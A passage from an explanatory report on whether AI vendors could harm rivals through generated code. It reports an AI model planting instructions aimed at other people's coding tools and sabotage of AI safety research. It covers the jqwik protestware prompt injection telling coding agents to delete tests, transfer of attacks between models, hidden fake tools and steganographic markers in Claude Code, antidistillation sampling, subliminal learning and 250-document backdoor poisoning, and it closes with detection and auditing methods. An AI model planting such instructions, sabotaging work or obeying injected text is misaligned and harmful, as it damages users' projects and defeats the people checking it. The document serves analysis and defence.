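| DeepSeek-R1 failed | 71 | 202 | 273 |
| DeepSeek-R1 resisted | 9 | 348 | 357 |
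| Total | 80 | 550 | 630 |

Of the 80 attacks that worked on GPT-5, 71 also worked on DeepSeek-R1, a transfer rate of 89%. In the other direction, the rate is 71 out of 273, or 26%. Both rates count the same 71 attacks, and much of the difference between them comes from DeepSeek-R1 failing more often. The two models do share weaknesses, since only about 35 attacks would have worked on both if their failures had been unrelated.

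For a vendor that wants to spare its own model, the number of attacks that work only on the rival's model matters more than the transfer rate. In this test, 202 attacks worked on DeepSeek-R1 but not on GPT-5, and nine worked only on GPT-5. The vendor of a robust model would therefore have far more attacks to choose from than the vendor of a weaker one.

Harming only one rival is harder. Of the 273 attacks that worked on DeepSeek-R1, 146 also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so at most 127 could have affected DeepSeek-R1 alone, and probably fewer, because other models also failed on some of those 127. A vendor that planted such text would mostly be harming every model less robust than its own, possibly including its older and cheaper ones. In the Gray Swan competition, for example, attacks on Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded more than twice as often as attacks on Opus 4.5.

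A vendor whose model wrote the code might be better able than an outside attacker to tailor planted text to a later agent's task. In a small experiment by Korgul and colleagues, rewording planted text to mention the agent's current task raised the average attack success rate from 3.3% to 18.6% on a calendar task and from 6.7% to 16.7% on a food delivery task. The agent that builds the shop's queue knows a lot about the project, so it could guess what a later agent will have to do there.

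### Whether the difference lasts

Code can stay in use for years, while the models that read it change every few months. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Settings can also matter, as the same attacks worked on Kimi K2 30% of the time when it reasoned before answering and 35% when it didn't. A file that misleads a rival's agent today may be harmless to it after the next update, and an update to the vendor's own model could make that model vulnerable to the file.

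Chance also makes it hard to confirm that an attack is selective. Attacks that had succeeded in the competition often failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model, so a single failure on another model is weak evidence that it is immune.

Suppose a vendor has its own agent read a suspect file 300 times and nothing goes wrong. With 95% confidence, the true failure rate is at most about 1%, by the standard rule of thumb of dividing 3 by the number of trials. If its customers' agents read similar files 50,000 times, as many as 500 of those readings could cause harm. The vendor could run more tests, but its customers' projects, settings and harnesses would still differ from the ones it tested.

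Testing a rival's model also risks exposing the vendor. If the rival hosts the model, the tests pass through its servers and may leave records that show what the vendor was doing. Open models avoid this risk because the vendor can run them privately.

### The jqwik case

On 25 May 2026, Johannes Link released version 1.10.0 of jqwik, a free library he maintains for testing Java programs. During every test run, it printed an instruction for coding agents to ignore their earlier instructions and delete all jqwik tests and code. Link considers large-scale generative AI deeply unethical and didn't want coding agents to use his project.

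The program then sent control codes that erased the line from an interactive terminal, so a person watching the screen wouldn't see it. The line remained in saved logs and in the raw output that many harnesses pass to a model. As *protestware for coding agents* (2026) points out, an agent trying to fix a failing build reads this output. Whether the agent saw the instruction therefore depended on its harness, and if it did, the model mostly determined whether it obeyed.

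Two days after the release, the developer Ramon Batllet noticed the odd line following an automatic update. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, had flagged the instruction during the first test run and refused to follow it, and it helped him trace the line to jqwik. *Protestware by open source maintainer to hinder agentic coding* (2026), from the security company Snyk, reports that the impact seemed limited but warns that a weaker agent might have obeyed the instruction.

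Batllet objected to the method more than to the protest. In comments quoted by TechSpot, he argued that it would hurt the person whose work the agent deleted, since the agent has no interests of its own. HD Moore, who runs the security company runZero, said the change "just seems mean", because it hid the message and probably put users' tests at risk.

Link denies hiding anything. In *The Jqwik Anti-AI Affair* (2026), he writes that the change was visible in the public source code from 23 May, that he mentioned it on social media, and that the release notes and user guide warned against using jqwik with coding agents. Snyk reports that the original notes didn't mention the hidden behaviour. Both accounts can be true, because a warning against using agents need not mention that the library will tell them to delete files. Link says he described this behaviour explicitly in the notes only after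 Batllet complained.

Link also says he never expected the line to work, because he was sure commercial agents could detect such a crude injection. He says there is no evidence that it ever worked. Version 1.10.1 told agents not to use the library and to ignore its test results, rather than to delete anything. It also left the message visible unless the user chose to hide it.

*protestware for coding agents* describes the jqwik protest as apparently the first of its kind to aim its text at a program instead of a person. The instruction addressed coding agents in general and didn't single out a vendor. The case gives little evidence about how agents differ, because only Claude Code's response is well documented. The competition results are much better evidence that some agents would have followed an instruction that others refused.

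### Generated code and a particular rival

None of these studies or incidents involved AI-generated code that harmed a particular rival's agent. Researchers and competition participants designed the attacks in the experiments, sometimes with automated tools, and a person wrote the jqwik instruction. In the closest case with an AI author, Claude Mythos 5 planted instructions for other people's coding tools during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, but nothing suggests that it was targeting a competitor of Anthropic.

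Researchers have shown in an experiment that text can harm one company's model and spare several others. A vendor's model could in principle put such text into its customers' code, but this has not been shown to happen.

A vendor could single out a rival's agent with a plain-language instruction instead of an adversarial example. The instruction could name the agent or sit in a file meant mainly for it, as CLAUDE.md is for Claude Code. But people could also read the instruction and see which agent it targeted. Hiding it from them doesn't make it selective. The invisible characters in Pillar Security's rules file, for example, worked on both Cursor and GitHub Copilot.

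A vendor may find it hardest to harm a rival's model without harming its own when the rival has trained on the vendor's answers. The two models may then share more weaknesses, so an attack that works on the rival's model would be more likely to work on the vendor's too. A similar effect, called subliminal learning, occurs when models with the same starting point pass on hidden traits through unrelated data.

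## Harm to rival models trained on a vendor's output

A rival's model can also pick up flaws by training on code that a vendor's model wrote. The rival may collect this code from public repositories, such as the online shop's, or use distillation, which means asking the vendor's model millions of questions and training on the answers. Distillation gives vendors a motive to make their output harmful to models trained on it.

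### Why vendors object to distillation

AI companies routinely distil their own large models (teachers) into smaller, cheaper ones (students). *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes this authorized use from copying without permission, and says it is hard to discourage the copying without also discouraging the authorized use.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese companies of copying Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers. MiniMax, one of the three, moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes further campaigns by seven Chinese labs, the largest by Alibaba.

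| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What the company mainly sought |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, safe replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents and tool use |
| Alibaba (May to July 2026) | Over 151 million | Written-out reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

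Anthropic's commercial objection to distillation is that a competitor can use it to gain powerful abilities much faster and more cheaply than by developing them itself. Anthropic also argues that a distilled model loses the original's safeguards, and that copying undermines US limits on chip exports to China. The argument about safeguards is the strongest if distilled models acquire dangerous abilities. Anthropic reports from its own research that they can, even when the exchanges they are trained on contain little about dangerous subjects.

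Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic traced the campaigns through private records such as network addresses and payment details. The US government has backed the general accusation. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports an April memo in which the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, blamed actors based mostly in China. In September, three US security agencies named six Chinese companies, including all four in the table. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies acknowledged that distillation is a common and legitimate practice. It adds that American AI companies face lawsuits from authors, artists and publishers who accuse them of training on copyrighted work without permission.

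DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax have apparently not answered the February post in public. DeepSeek did answer an earlier version of the charge in 2025, when it told the reviewers of its R1 paper in Nature that R1 had not learned by copying the reasoning of OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that R1's base model, like most others, had trained on web pages that included some AI-generated text. A vendor can't easily prevent this, because its own customers publish the text.

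Some of the copied exchanges also began as ordinary work. According to Anthropic, resellers often save their users' conversations with Claude without telling them, and labs buy these records for training. Anthropic also says that Moonshot answered requests from its own users with Claude instead of its Kimi model and kept the exchanges. If Anthropic made such answers worse to spoil the training data, it would first harm developers who had no part in the copying and, in Moonshot's case, didn't know they were using Claude.

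### Fake tools in Claude Code

Anthropic said in its February post that it was developing safeguards to make its models' output less useful for illicit distillation "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers". One attempt at such a safeguard became public by accident five weeks later.

On 31 March 2026, people noticed that Anthropic had shipped Claude Code with a file containing its full, readable source code. The programmer alex000kim read the code and described a feature that adds fake tools. A harness like Claude Code normally gives the model a list of its tools, with each one's name, purpose and instructions for calling it. When the feature is on, Claude Code asks Anthropic's server to add definitions of tools that don't exist. The setting's name includes the words "anti-distillation", so the aim is almost certainly to mislead anyone who records the traffic to train a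 competing agent, whose model would then learn to expect the fake tools.

Whether the feature would work is much less clear. According to alex000kim, the server adds the decoys after the request has left the customer's machine. Someone recording at the customer's end would then see them only if Claude's answers mentioned or called them. If Claude ignored the decoys, a model trained on its answers might learn to ignore them too. alex000kim thought anyone serious about distilling from this traffic could find a way around the feature in about an hour.

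Anthropic could also switch the feature on and off remotely, so the source code doesn't show whether any customer's requests ever contained decoys. The leak is good evidence that Anthropic built a feature meant to spoil a competitor's training data, but nobody has shown that a rival's model learned a fake tool or got worse because of one.

The decoys also sit in the prompt, not in the code the agent delivers. If the shop's developer had used Claude Code with the feature on, the published message queue would contain no fake tools, so a rival that collected it from a public repository would not pick up any. The developer's own agent would still have to read the decoys, which would take up some of its limited memory, and it might occasionally try to call one.

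### Hidden markers in Claude Code

Another concealed feature came to light at the end of June, when Thereallo (2026), a web developer researching privacy in Claude Code, found that the program could slightly alter its own system prompt depending on how the user connected. Penligent's *Claude Code Backdoor, Hidden Tracker, What the Prompt Steganography Actually Did* explains that the program could replace the apostrophe in "Today's" with a near-identical character and change the hyphens in the date to slashes. The sentence still looked normal to a person, but its punctuation carried a code that Anthropic's servers could read.

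The code reported whether a user's requests passed through an intermediary and whether that intermediary was on a hidden list of addresses. According to Ars Technica (2026), it also reported the user's time zone and possible links to Chinese AI labs. The sentence would have stayed the same on Thereallo's own machine, which connected to Anthropic in the standard way. Thereallo called the design weird but not malicious.

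Anthropic engineer Thariq Shihipar confirmed the feature on X. The security company Malwarebytes quotes Shihipar as calling it "an experiment we launched in March", meant to stop unauthorized resellers and protect against distillation. Shihipar said that Anthropic had already approved the code to remove it, and expected the change in a release on 1 July. Penligent notes that Anthropic didn't publish its own technical account.

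A week after that planned release, on 8 July, the Chinese government's National Vulnerability Database warned of "security backdoor vulnerabilities" in several versions of the tool, according to eWeek's *China's Claude Code Backdoor Warning Deepens Enterprise AI Security Divide* (2026). The database said the code could send users' locations and identifiers to remote servers without their consent, as Stan (2026) reports in *China's coding tools gain as Claude Code is flagged*. Anthropic repeated that the code was an experiment against illicit distillation, and added that its rules already barred users in China.

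In both accounts, Claude Code secretly sent information about its users' connections. The two sides disagree about whether to call this a backdoor. The word can mean any hidden behaviour that appears only under a chosen condition, which fits the markers. But many people take it to mean a hidden way into a computer, and the published accounts of the markers don't describe one. Each side also had an interest in its own version. Anthropic was defending a feature it had hidden from paying customers, while Stan reports that analysts expected the Chinese warning to push developers towards domestic coding tools, including one from Alibaba.

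This was concealed detection rather than sabotage. Nobody has reported that marked users got worse code. But a vendor that wanted to send a rival worse code would first have to recognise the rival's requests, and the markers could have helped with that.

The markers, like the fake tools, stayed in the prompt, so they would not have appeared in a public repository with the shop's code. A vendor would have to change the code itself to harm a rival that trains on public code.

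### Answers that are bad to learn from

Researchers have been testing since 2025 whether a vendor can give users good answers that make poor training data. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, changed how the teacher picks each fragment of text. Normally a model favours fragments that it considers likely. Their method also gives credit to fragments that would harm a student trained on them. Leaving out a setting for randomness, each possible fragment *x* gets the score

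$$\text{score}(x) = \log p(x) + \lambda\,\Delta(x)$$

Here *p(x)* is the teacher's probability for the fragment, *Δ(x)* is an estimate of how much training on it would raise a student's error, and *λ* is the weight given to that harm. The teacher then picks each fragment with probability proportional to *e* raised to its score.

Suppose the teacher would continue a sentence naturally with a probability of 70% and oddly with a probability of 30%. If harm to a student adds 1 to the odd continuation's score, its weight rises from 0.30 to about 0.82, while the natural continuation's weight stays at 0.70. The teacher then picks the odd continuation 54% of the time. Even this modest setting makes the text noticeably stranger to readers.

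The vendor can't see the rival's student model, so it has to estimate the harm on a stand-in. Savani and colleagues used a small Qwen model as the stand-in and a small Llama model as the real student, and the damage carried over to the Llama model. On school and competition mathematics, the teacher could still answer about 70% of problems correctly while its output left the student worse than if it had never trained on that output. When the researchers instead made the teacher's choices more random, its accuracy had to fall to 20% before the student was harmed as much.

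In the published examples of what users would see, the teacher's reasoning at 82% accuracy was almost normal, apart from calling a girl saving for a wallet "Stingy Betty". At 71%, its reasoning about a painter's sales repeated the word "fiber" and included a claim that it wasn't designed to help with sales calculations, but the worked solution underneath was clear and correct. At 28%, much of the reasoning was nonsense in two languages.

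Measuring accuracy alone therefore understates the harm to users. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that the method often produces incoherent grammar and loops of repeated words, and that another defence, DOGe, abruptly changes the subject. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) reports reasoning that switched to another language after an English question. It uses the term "anti-distillation hacking" for cases where a defended model's final answers stay correct while its reasoning gets worse. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) avoids some of these problems by rewriting the reasoning afterwards, which doesn't affect the teacher's ability to find correct answers. It reports success against students of up to 32 billion parameters.

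These defences mostly alter the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. A customer who only wants working code may never read that reasoning, so damage is easy to hide there. But the reasoning doesn't go into a public repository. To make public code harmful to rival models trained on it, a vendor would have to choose odd names, structures or methods in the program itself, which would still have to run and pass the customer's tests. A developer would probably notice code as strange as the reasoning in Savani and colleagues' middle example.

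### Whether more training repairs the student

All of these results measure the student immediately after distillation, but a company building a serious model would train it further. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) followed distillation with reinforcement learning, in which the student tries many problems and training rewards correct answers.

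They trained a very small student on output that antidistillation sampling had altered to three degrees:

| Level of poisoning | Teacher's loss of accuracy (relative) | Student after reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 10% | Almost as good as an unpoisoned student |
| Mild | 30% | Almost as good as an unpoisoned student |
| High | 86% | Still worse |

The students with low and mild poisoning outperformed a model trained by reinforcement learning without distillation, so the rival would have gained from copying the teacher despite the defence. Only the highest level did lasting harm, which Javaheri and colleagues attribute to the student having a very bad teacher. They doubt that a vendor could accept even the 10% loss, because its customers would move to a competitor.

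The same team also tested showing customers only a summary of the model's reasoning, a defence the major vendors already use. They had another model rebuild the reasoning from summaries produced by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. After reinforcement learning, students trained on the rebuilt reasoning did about as well as students trained on the full originals. The researchers concluded that changing single answers is unlikely to stop distillation, and that looking for patterns across many requests is more promising. They made an exception for filters on narrow subjects, such as Fable 5's cybersecurity filter, which reportedly stopped one attempt.

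The students had at most 3 billion parameters and all the problems were mathematical, so the result may not hold for a leading company's coding model. There is also reason to expect a different result for code. A mathematics problem usually has one correct answer, so a student that gets it wrong loses its reward, but code can pass every test and still contain a security flaw. If the shop's queue worked but let strangers read customers' orders, a student that reproduced it would earn a full reward unless a test covered that flaw. Further training might therefore repair a student's general ability without stopping it from writing insecure code, though neither team tested this.

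### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Subliminal learning would be much harder to spot, because the harmful data looks normal. Cloud and colleagues described it in 2025. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a love of owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed everything but the numbers, then trained a student model on the lists. The student named owls as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training. Students also picked up traits from a teacher's code and written reasoning, and some traits were harmful.

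The main obstacle for a vendor hoping to harm a rival is that the effect generally appeared only when the teacher and student were derived from the same original model. A student from another model family learned the numbers but did not acquire the trait. A likely explanation is that the trait leaves slight patterns in the teacher's output, and only a model with nearly the same weights acquires the trait from them.

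The effect is also fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments with open models, using 10,000 lists of numbers for each animal. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The trait transferred best when the add-on was medium-sized, and not at all when the researchers trained every weight. They found no effect in Llama 3.1 at any add-on size they tried.

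Even when a trait passed on, it usually depended on the wording around the question. In one test, a Qwen student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the system prompt matched the one used in its training. With no system prompt, it did so in 12.9%, close to the original model's 8.9%. A trait that a rival's model learned this way might never appear in the rival's own product, which would have a different system prompt.

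For code in public repositories, this mechanism would tend to affect the vendor's own later models more than its competitors' models. The vendor's next model may well share a starting point with the current one, if the company builds on an earlier version, whereas a competitor that trains its own model from scratch has a different starting point. The most likely outside victims are companies that build on a model whose weights the vendor has released, such as Alibaba's Qwen or Google's Gemma. Even they would be training on a mixture of code from many sources, and nobody has shown that a trait can be passed on through such a mixture.

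### How few documents a backdoor needs

A vendor could also try to plant a backdoor in its rivals' models through their training data. Researchers used to express the amount of poisoned data needed as a share of the total, for example 0.1%. By that measure, large models were safe in practice, because no attacker could write 0.1% of their training data.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, showed that the share is the wrong measure, at least for a simple backdoor. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The documents taught the models to write gibberish after a particular trigger. With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked at every size, although the largest models read more than 20 times as much clean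 text as the smallest. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens (fragments of text), so their share of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens was

$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\%$$

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data when the team fine-tuned models. With Llama 3.1 8B, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack.

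A vendor whose agent writes a lot of public code could easily produce 250 poisoned files, about one for every 1,800 pull requests that five leading agents made in six months. But developers would have to accept the poisoned code into their projects, and the files would also have to get into the rival's training set. AI companies commonly remove near-duplicates and low-quality files before training.

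The study shows that models can be made to produce gibberish, which is far from showing that they can be made to sabotage code. Anthropic, which took part in the study, limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes effects. Writing subtly insecure code for one kind of customer is much more complicated and may need more examples. The largest model tested was also far smaller than today's leading ones. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the training that turns a raw model into a finished assistant, and in a separate experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

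The result also depends on a trigger phrase. If the phrase appears almost nowhere else, hardly any clean examples train the model to respond to it normally. Far more clean examples would counteract a general bad habit. To make a rival's model write message queues that lose orders, the vendor's files would have to outweigh all the good queues in the training data, and 250 files would probably change very little.

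### When the vendor trains on the same code

A vendor that planted flaws in public code would also add them to its own future training data. The deterrent effect would depend on the kind of flaw. Insecure coding patterns spread across thousands of files would be hard for the vendor to remove, because its customers edit, copy and combine what its agent writes. Accidental flaws already return to later models this way, as Ji and colleagues warned.

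A vendor that knows a backdoor's trigger can avoid the backdoor more easily than it can avoid general sabotage. It could search its own training data for the trigger and delete every file that contained it, while its rivals wouldn't know what to look for. Training on the same public code as the vendor therefore protects rivals better against general sabotage than against a backdoor.

The vendor still couldn't choose which rival to harm. Anyone who collected the files could train on them, including universities and the vendor's partners, and developers who later used those models might activate the backdoor by accident. Deleting the files wouldn't remove copies others had already made. Anyone who discovered the trigger could search public repositories for projects that contained it, and many of those projects' histories would show which agent wrote the code.

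## How hidden bias and sabotage can be detected

Whether anyone can detect a hidden bias depends on what they can see. Every customer can see the model's answers and the code it writes. A company that runs its own copy of a model can also examine the model itself, but only the vendor can see what happens on its own servers.

### Changing one detail in the prompt

A paired-prompt test sends a model the same request twice with one detail changed, such as the customer's name. Suppose a company that runs an online shop suspects that its agent writes worse code for it because it also trains AI models. The company can request the same message queue under its own name and under an invented one, then compare the flaws in the code. A difference in one pair isn't enough to show bias, because models also make mistakes at random.

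The number of answers needed depends on the size of the gap. CrowdStrike's rates for DeepSeek-R1, 19% and 27.2%, make a realistic example. The usual formula for the size of each group is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

Here *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the two flaw rates and *p̄* is their average. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. The result is 414 answers in each group.

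That figure assumes independent answers, but five answers to one task resemble each other more than answers to five different tasks do. If answers to the same task have a correlation of 0.5, each group needs 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times as many answers, or about 1,240. Giving both names the same tasks offsets part of this increase, because differences in task difficulty then affect both groups.

McNemar's test, which *CodeAssay* (2026) uses to compare two styles of prompt, suits this design because it counts only the tasks on which the two versions disagree. Suppose 60 of 400 tasks produce flawed code only under the shop's name and 30 only under the invented one. If the name made no difference, a split that uneven would occur about 0.2% of the time. But a tester who tries 20 names should expect one result below the 5% threshold by chance, and has to correct for that.

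### Differences that have nothing to do with the customer

The two prompts may differ in more than the name. *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) reports that models wrote more vulnerable code as prompts became less clear, complete and consistent. If a tester writes one prompt more carefully than the other, a difference in vulnerabilities may come from the writing rather than the name.

Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran (2026) used two controls against this problem in *SecDrift*, which tested whether models write less secure code for critical industries such as nuclear power. Automatic checkers flagged 14.0% of the programs written for plain requests, 13.2% when only the terminology changed, and 11.4% when the request described a realistic industrial setting. The lower rate for realistic requests could be due to chance, and those requests also changed the inputs or parameters in six of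 the nine tasks.

The study's other control was a placebo, a set of requests set in two ordinary industries, online shopping and online education. These gave a rate of 10.5%, so critical industries didn't seem to have a particular effect. But the study had only 235 programs from plain requests and would probably have missed a difference of less than about six percentage points. The shop could use the names of several companies that don't compete with the vendor as its placebo.

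Random variation can also look like favouritism. For *Identity or Prompt Noise?* (2026), Eren, Barron and colleagues ran 30.7 million programs written by seven models that had been told to adopt a gender, a country or an occupation. To measure how much difference chance alone would produce, they shuffled these labels among the answers to each task 1,000 times. In the raw results, country seemed to matter most in 12 of 14 comparisons, because each country had fewer programs and so a less reliable average. But the typical spread between countries was no larger than in the shuffled data. Occupation had a small, repeatable effect on the form of the code but no consistent effect on whether it worked.

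Someone could easily mislead readers with data like those in Gupta and colleagues' study of user descriptions. For GPT-OSS-120B, a security checker raised 48 warnings with the neutral prompt and between 34 and 71 with each user description. Anyone who published only the highest count could report a 48% increase, although the full results show no systematic pattern.

A good paired test can detect a difference whether or not anyone intended it, but it will miss a difference that depends on a condition nobody thought to vary. A vendor may also recognise the account rather than the name, so the tester should send some requests from a separate account. Generating 828 programs is fairly cheap. Most of the expense is in grading, which is preferably done by someone who doesn't know which name each program was for.

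### Restrictions that affect few requests

Anthropic estimated that its silent limits on Fable 5 would affect about 0.03% of traffic. A tester who sends *n* random requests has the following chance of including at least one affected request:

$$1 - (1 - 0.0003)^n$$

A tester would need about 10,000 random requests for a 95% chance of getting at least one affected answer, and even then wouldn't know which answer was weakened. Collecting 414 affected answers, enough to measure a gap like CrowdStrike's, would take about 1.4 million random requests.

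Targeting the suspected subject makes testing manageable. If the tester asks only for model-training software and the limits apply to half of those requests, five requests have a 97% chance of including at least one that is affected, and about 830 should include 414. Anthropic had published the subjects that Fable 5's limits covered. Without such a disclosure, a tester has to guess them from the vendor's commercial interests.

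Sending the same requests to several vendors' models helps show whether a problem is specific to one model. VIBench does this for provider bias by using unaffiliated models as controls. For security, Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran found flaw rates from 11.6% to 16.1% among the models that answered every request, so one model's poor score is weak evidence of sabotage. A model that does worse than the others only on work that competes with its vendor deserves a closer look. The comparison can't reveal a bias that all the models share, such as the general preference for Google and Amazon, and it requires paying several vendors.

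### Searching the code for flaws and suppliers

Static analysis searches source code for known dangerous patterns without running it. Many of the tools are free and run in minutes, so a team can check every change. They find common mistakes regardless of who made them, but they miss a lot. The two tools in Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran's study raised no warnings for six of the nine types of flaw. The researchers then read 90 programs from those six groups and found vulnerabilities in 24, including 14 of the 15 in the cross-site scripting group.

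The number of warnings is also a poor measure of security. When *CodeAssay* asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to pay attention to security, low-severity warnings rose from 0 to 20 across 185 tasks, but this doesn't show that the code got worse. Such tools also have no information about what a program is supposed to do. A queue that loses orders under heavy traffic may contain no suspicious line, so finding the fault would require testing it under that load.

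Lock-in requires a different search because the code may have no flaws. A provider inventory lists every outside service the software uses, the company behind it, and who or what chose it. A simple script can find most of these services from imports and web addresses, the same signs that VIBench counts. If the shop runs the script every month, it will notice when the agent adds the queue vendor's storage and translation services as well. The inventory can't show whether a choice was biased, and a person has to add an estimate of the switching cost.

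A software bill of materials is a formal list of the packages in a program and their versions. It lets a team check within minutes whether the program uses a package just found to be compromised. Most tools build the list from package files, so it may omit services that the code contacts directly by web address.

Signed provenance is a digitally signed record of the source code and build system that produced a file. If a project builds each release from its public source and signs that record, users can spot a release like the compromised XZ Utils package, which contained material missing from the source. Signed provenance wouldn't have stopped the SolarWinds attack, because the intruders controlled the build system and the company signed the result. A team can keep a similar record for generated code by noting the model, harness version and prompt behind each change. The record doesn't show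 whether the code is good, but the team can use it to find what to recheck if a particular version turns out to be faulty.

### Review by another vendor's model

AI reviewers catch ordinary bugs well. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes a test in which twelve current models reviewed correct and faulty versions of the same hardware designs. Eleven of them missed at most 3.5% of the faulty versions. The models differed much more in false alarms, rejecting between 2% and 59% of the correct designs. Before relying on an AI reviewer, a team should therefore test it on code known to be correct.

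Deliberate sabotage is much harder to find. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), an expert ran ten AI experiments honestly, then produced 12 sabotaged versions. Human auditors had 90 minutes, AI assistance and the full record of the work. Given one sabotaged and one honest project, they would have rated the sabotaged one as more suspicious 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They fully identified the sabotage in 17% of cases. Claude Fable 5.1, working alone, scored 73% and 32% on the same measures, but the sample was too small to be sure it was better than the human auditors.

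False alarms would be a serious problem. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if 1% of projects were sabotaged, only about 1.6% of those the human auditors flagged would be sabotaged. A team reviewing ordinary code may do better, because the saboteur in this study was an expert who already knew the honest results, and research leaves more room for misleading choices than a message queue does. The auditors also found different things, and combining the best findings of two people raised the average score from 21.9% to 33.9%, which is a good reason to use reviewers who don't think alike.

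Using the same vendor's model as author and reviewer is also a poor choice because models can prefer their own writing. *AIs Favoring AIs*, by Laurito, Davis and colleagues, reported early experiments in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to prefer text written by AI. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, by Xu, Li and Jiang, then measured models' preference for their own writing, using résumés of controlled quality. Models favoured their own versions over human ones by 67% to 82%. DeepSeek-V3 also preferred its own résumés to Llama's by 69% and to GPT-4o's by 28%, but GPT-4o and Llama had no consistent preference for their own work over other models'.

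A model's bias toward its own output may be weaker for code, because a reviewer can run the code. But *Bias in the Loop* (2026) points out that a reviewer may still favour code from its own model family because the style is familiar. A team can measure this with a method from *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), which compares a model's verdicts with test results. Suppose two models each write 100 programs, and 70 of each model's programs pass their tests. If one of the models reviews all 200 and approves 80 of its own and 72 of the other's, it overrates its own code by 10 percentage points and the other's by 2. Comparing totals can hide mistakes that cancel out, such as approving five bad programs and rejecting five good ones.

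Some precautions take very little effort. Xu and colleagues told the judge to ignore who wrote the text, or added the votes of smaller models, and reduced the bias against human writing by 17% to 63%. For code, the team can remove the author's name, since labels alone changed some reviewers' decisions in an earlier experiment. It can also remove comments from the reviewer's copy, since they are one place where misleading text can appear. When the reviewer chooses between two programs, it should see them in both orders. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) found accuracy gaps of 8% to 24% in third-party models, caused largely by the order of the options.

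A review model from another vendor has no reason to protect the first vendor, but it may be too harsh on a competitor's code. It may also share the first model's blind spots, such as the familiar-looking routines that misled GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Tests should settle disagreements where possible.

### Why double-compiling doesn't work for models

*Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) describes a way to catch a rigged compiler like Thompson's using its published source code and a second, independent compiler.

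1. Compile *s* with A, and check that the result is an exact copy of A.
2. Compile *s* with T. This gives a new compiler, B.
3. Compile *s* again with B. This gives another compiler, C.
4. Compare C with A, bit for bit.

B looks different from A because a different compiler, T, made it. But if *s* is A's true source code, B should behave exactly as A does, and compiling *s* with B should produce an identical copy of A. The suspect compiler took no part in making this output, C, so it could not have tampered with it. If C matches A, nothing in A is missing from the source. T may be slow and may even contain a backdoor, provided the backdoor doesn't affect this compilation in the same way as the suspect compiler's would.

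Wheeler demonstrated the method on a small compiler called tcc. The method shows only that a program matches its source code, so someone still has to read the source for flaws. It also needs a compiler that always produces the same output from the same input.

Language models don't meet that condition. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 6 to 11 different versions of the code in each experiment, all of them correct, even at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove randomness. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that even the probabilities inside a model vary between runs, most for choices that are neither nearly certain nor nearly impossible. A bit-for-bit mismatch between two models' programs is therefore not evidence of sabotage. The models themselves can't be checked by recompiling them either, because they have no readable source code. Someone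 would have to repeat a model's training, at enormous expense, and would still not expect to get identical weights.

Comparing what the programs do is more useful. The shop could have two vendors' models write the queue independently, send both queues the same 10,000 test orders, and investigate any difference. This would catch a queue that loses orders, unless both lost the same ones. It doubles the cost of writing the code, so it is worthwhile only for critical parts.

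Exact comparison does work for the harness, which vendors ship as ordinary files. Two customers can compare checksums (short codes computed from a file) to see whether they received the same version. The check is free, but it misses settings the harness later downloads from the vendor.

### Auditing a model for hidden aims

An auditor with more access can look for the hidden behaviour in the model itself. Researchers test how well this works by training a model to have a secret aim, then asking other people or AI agents to find it.

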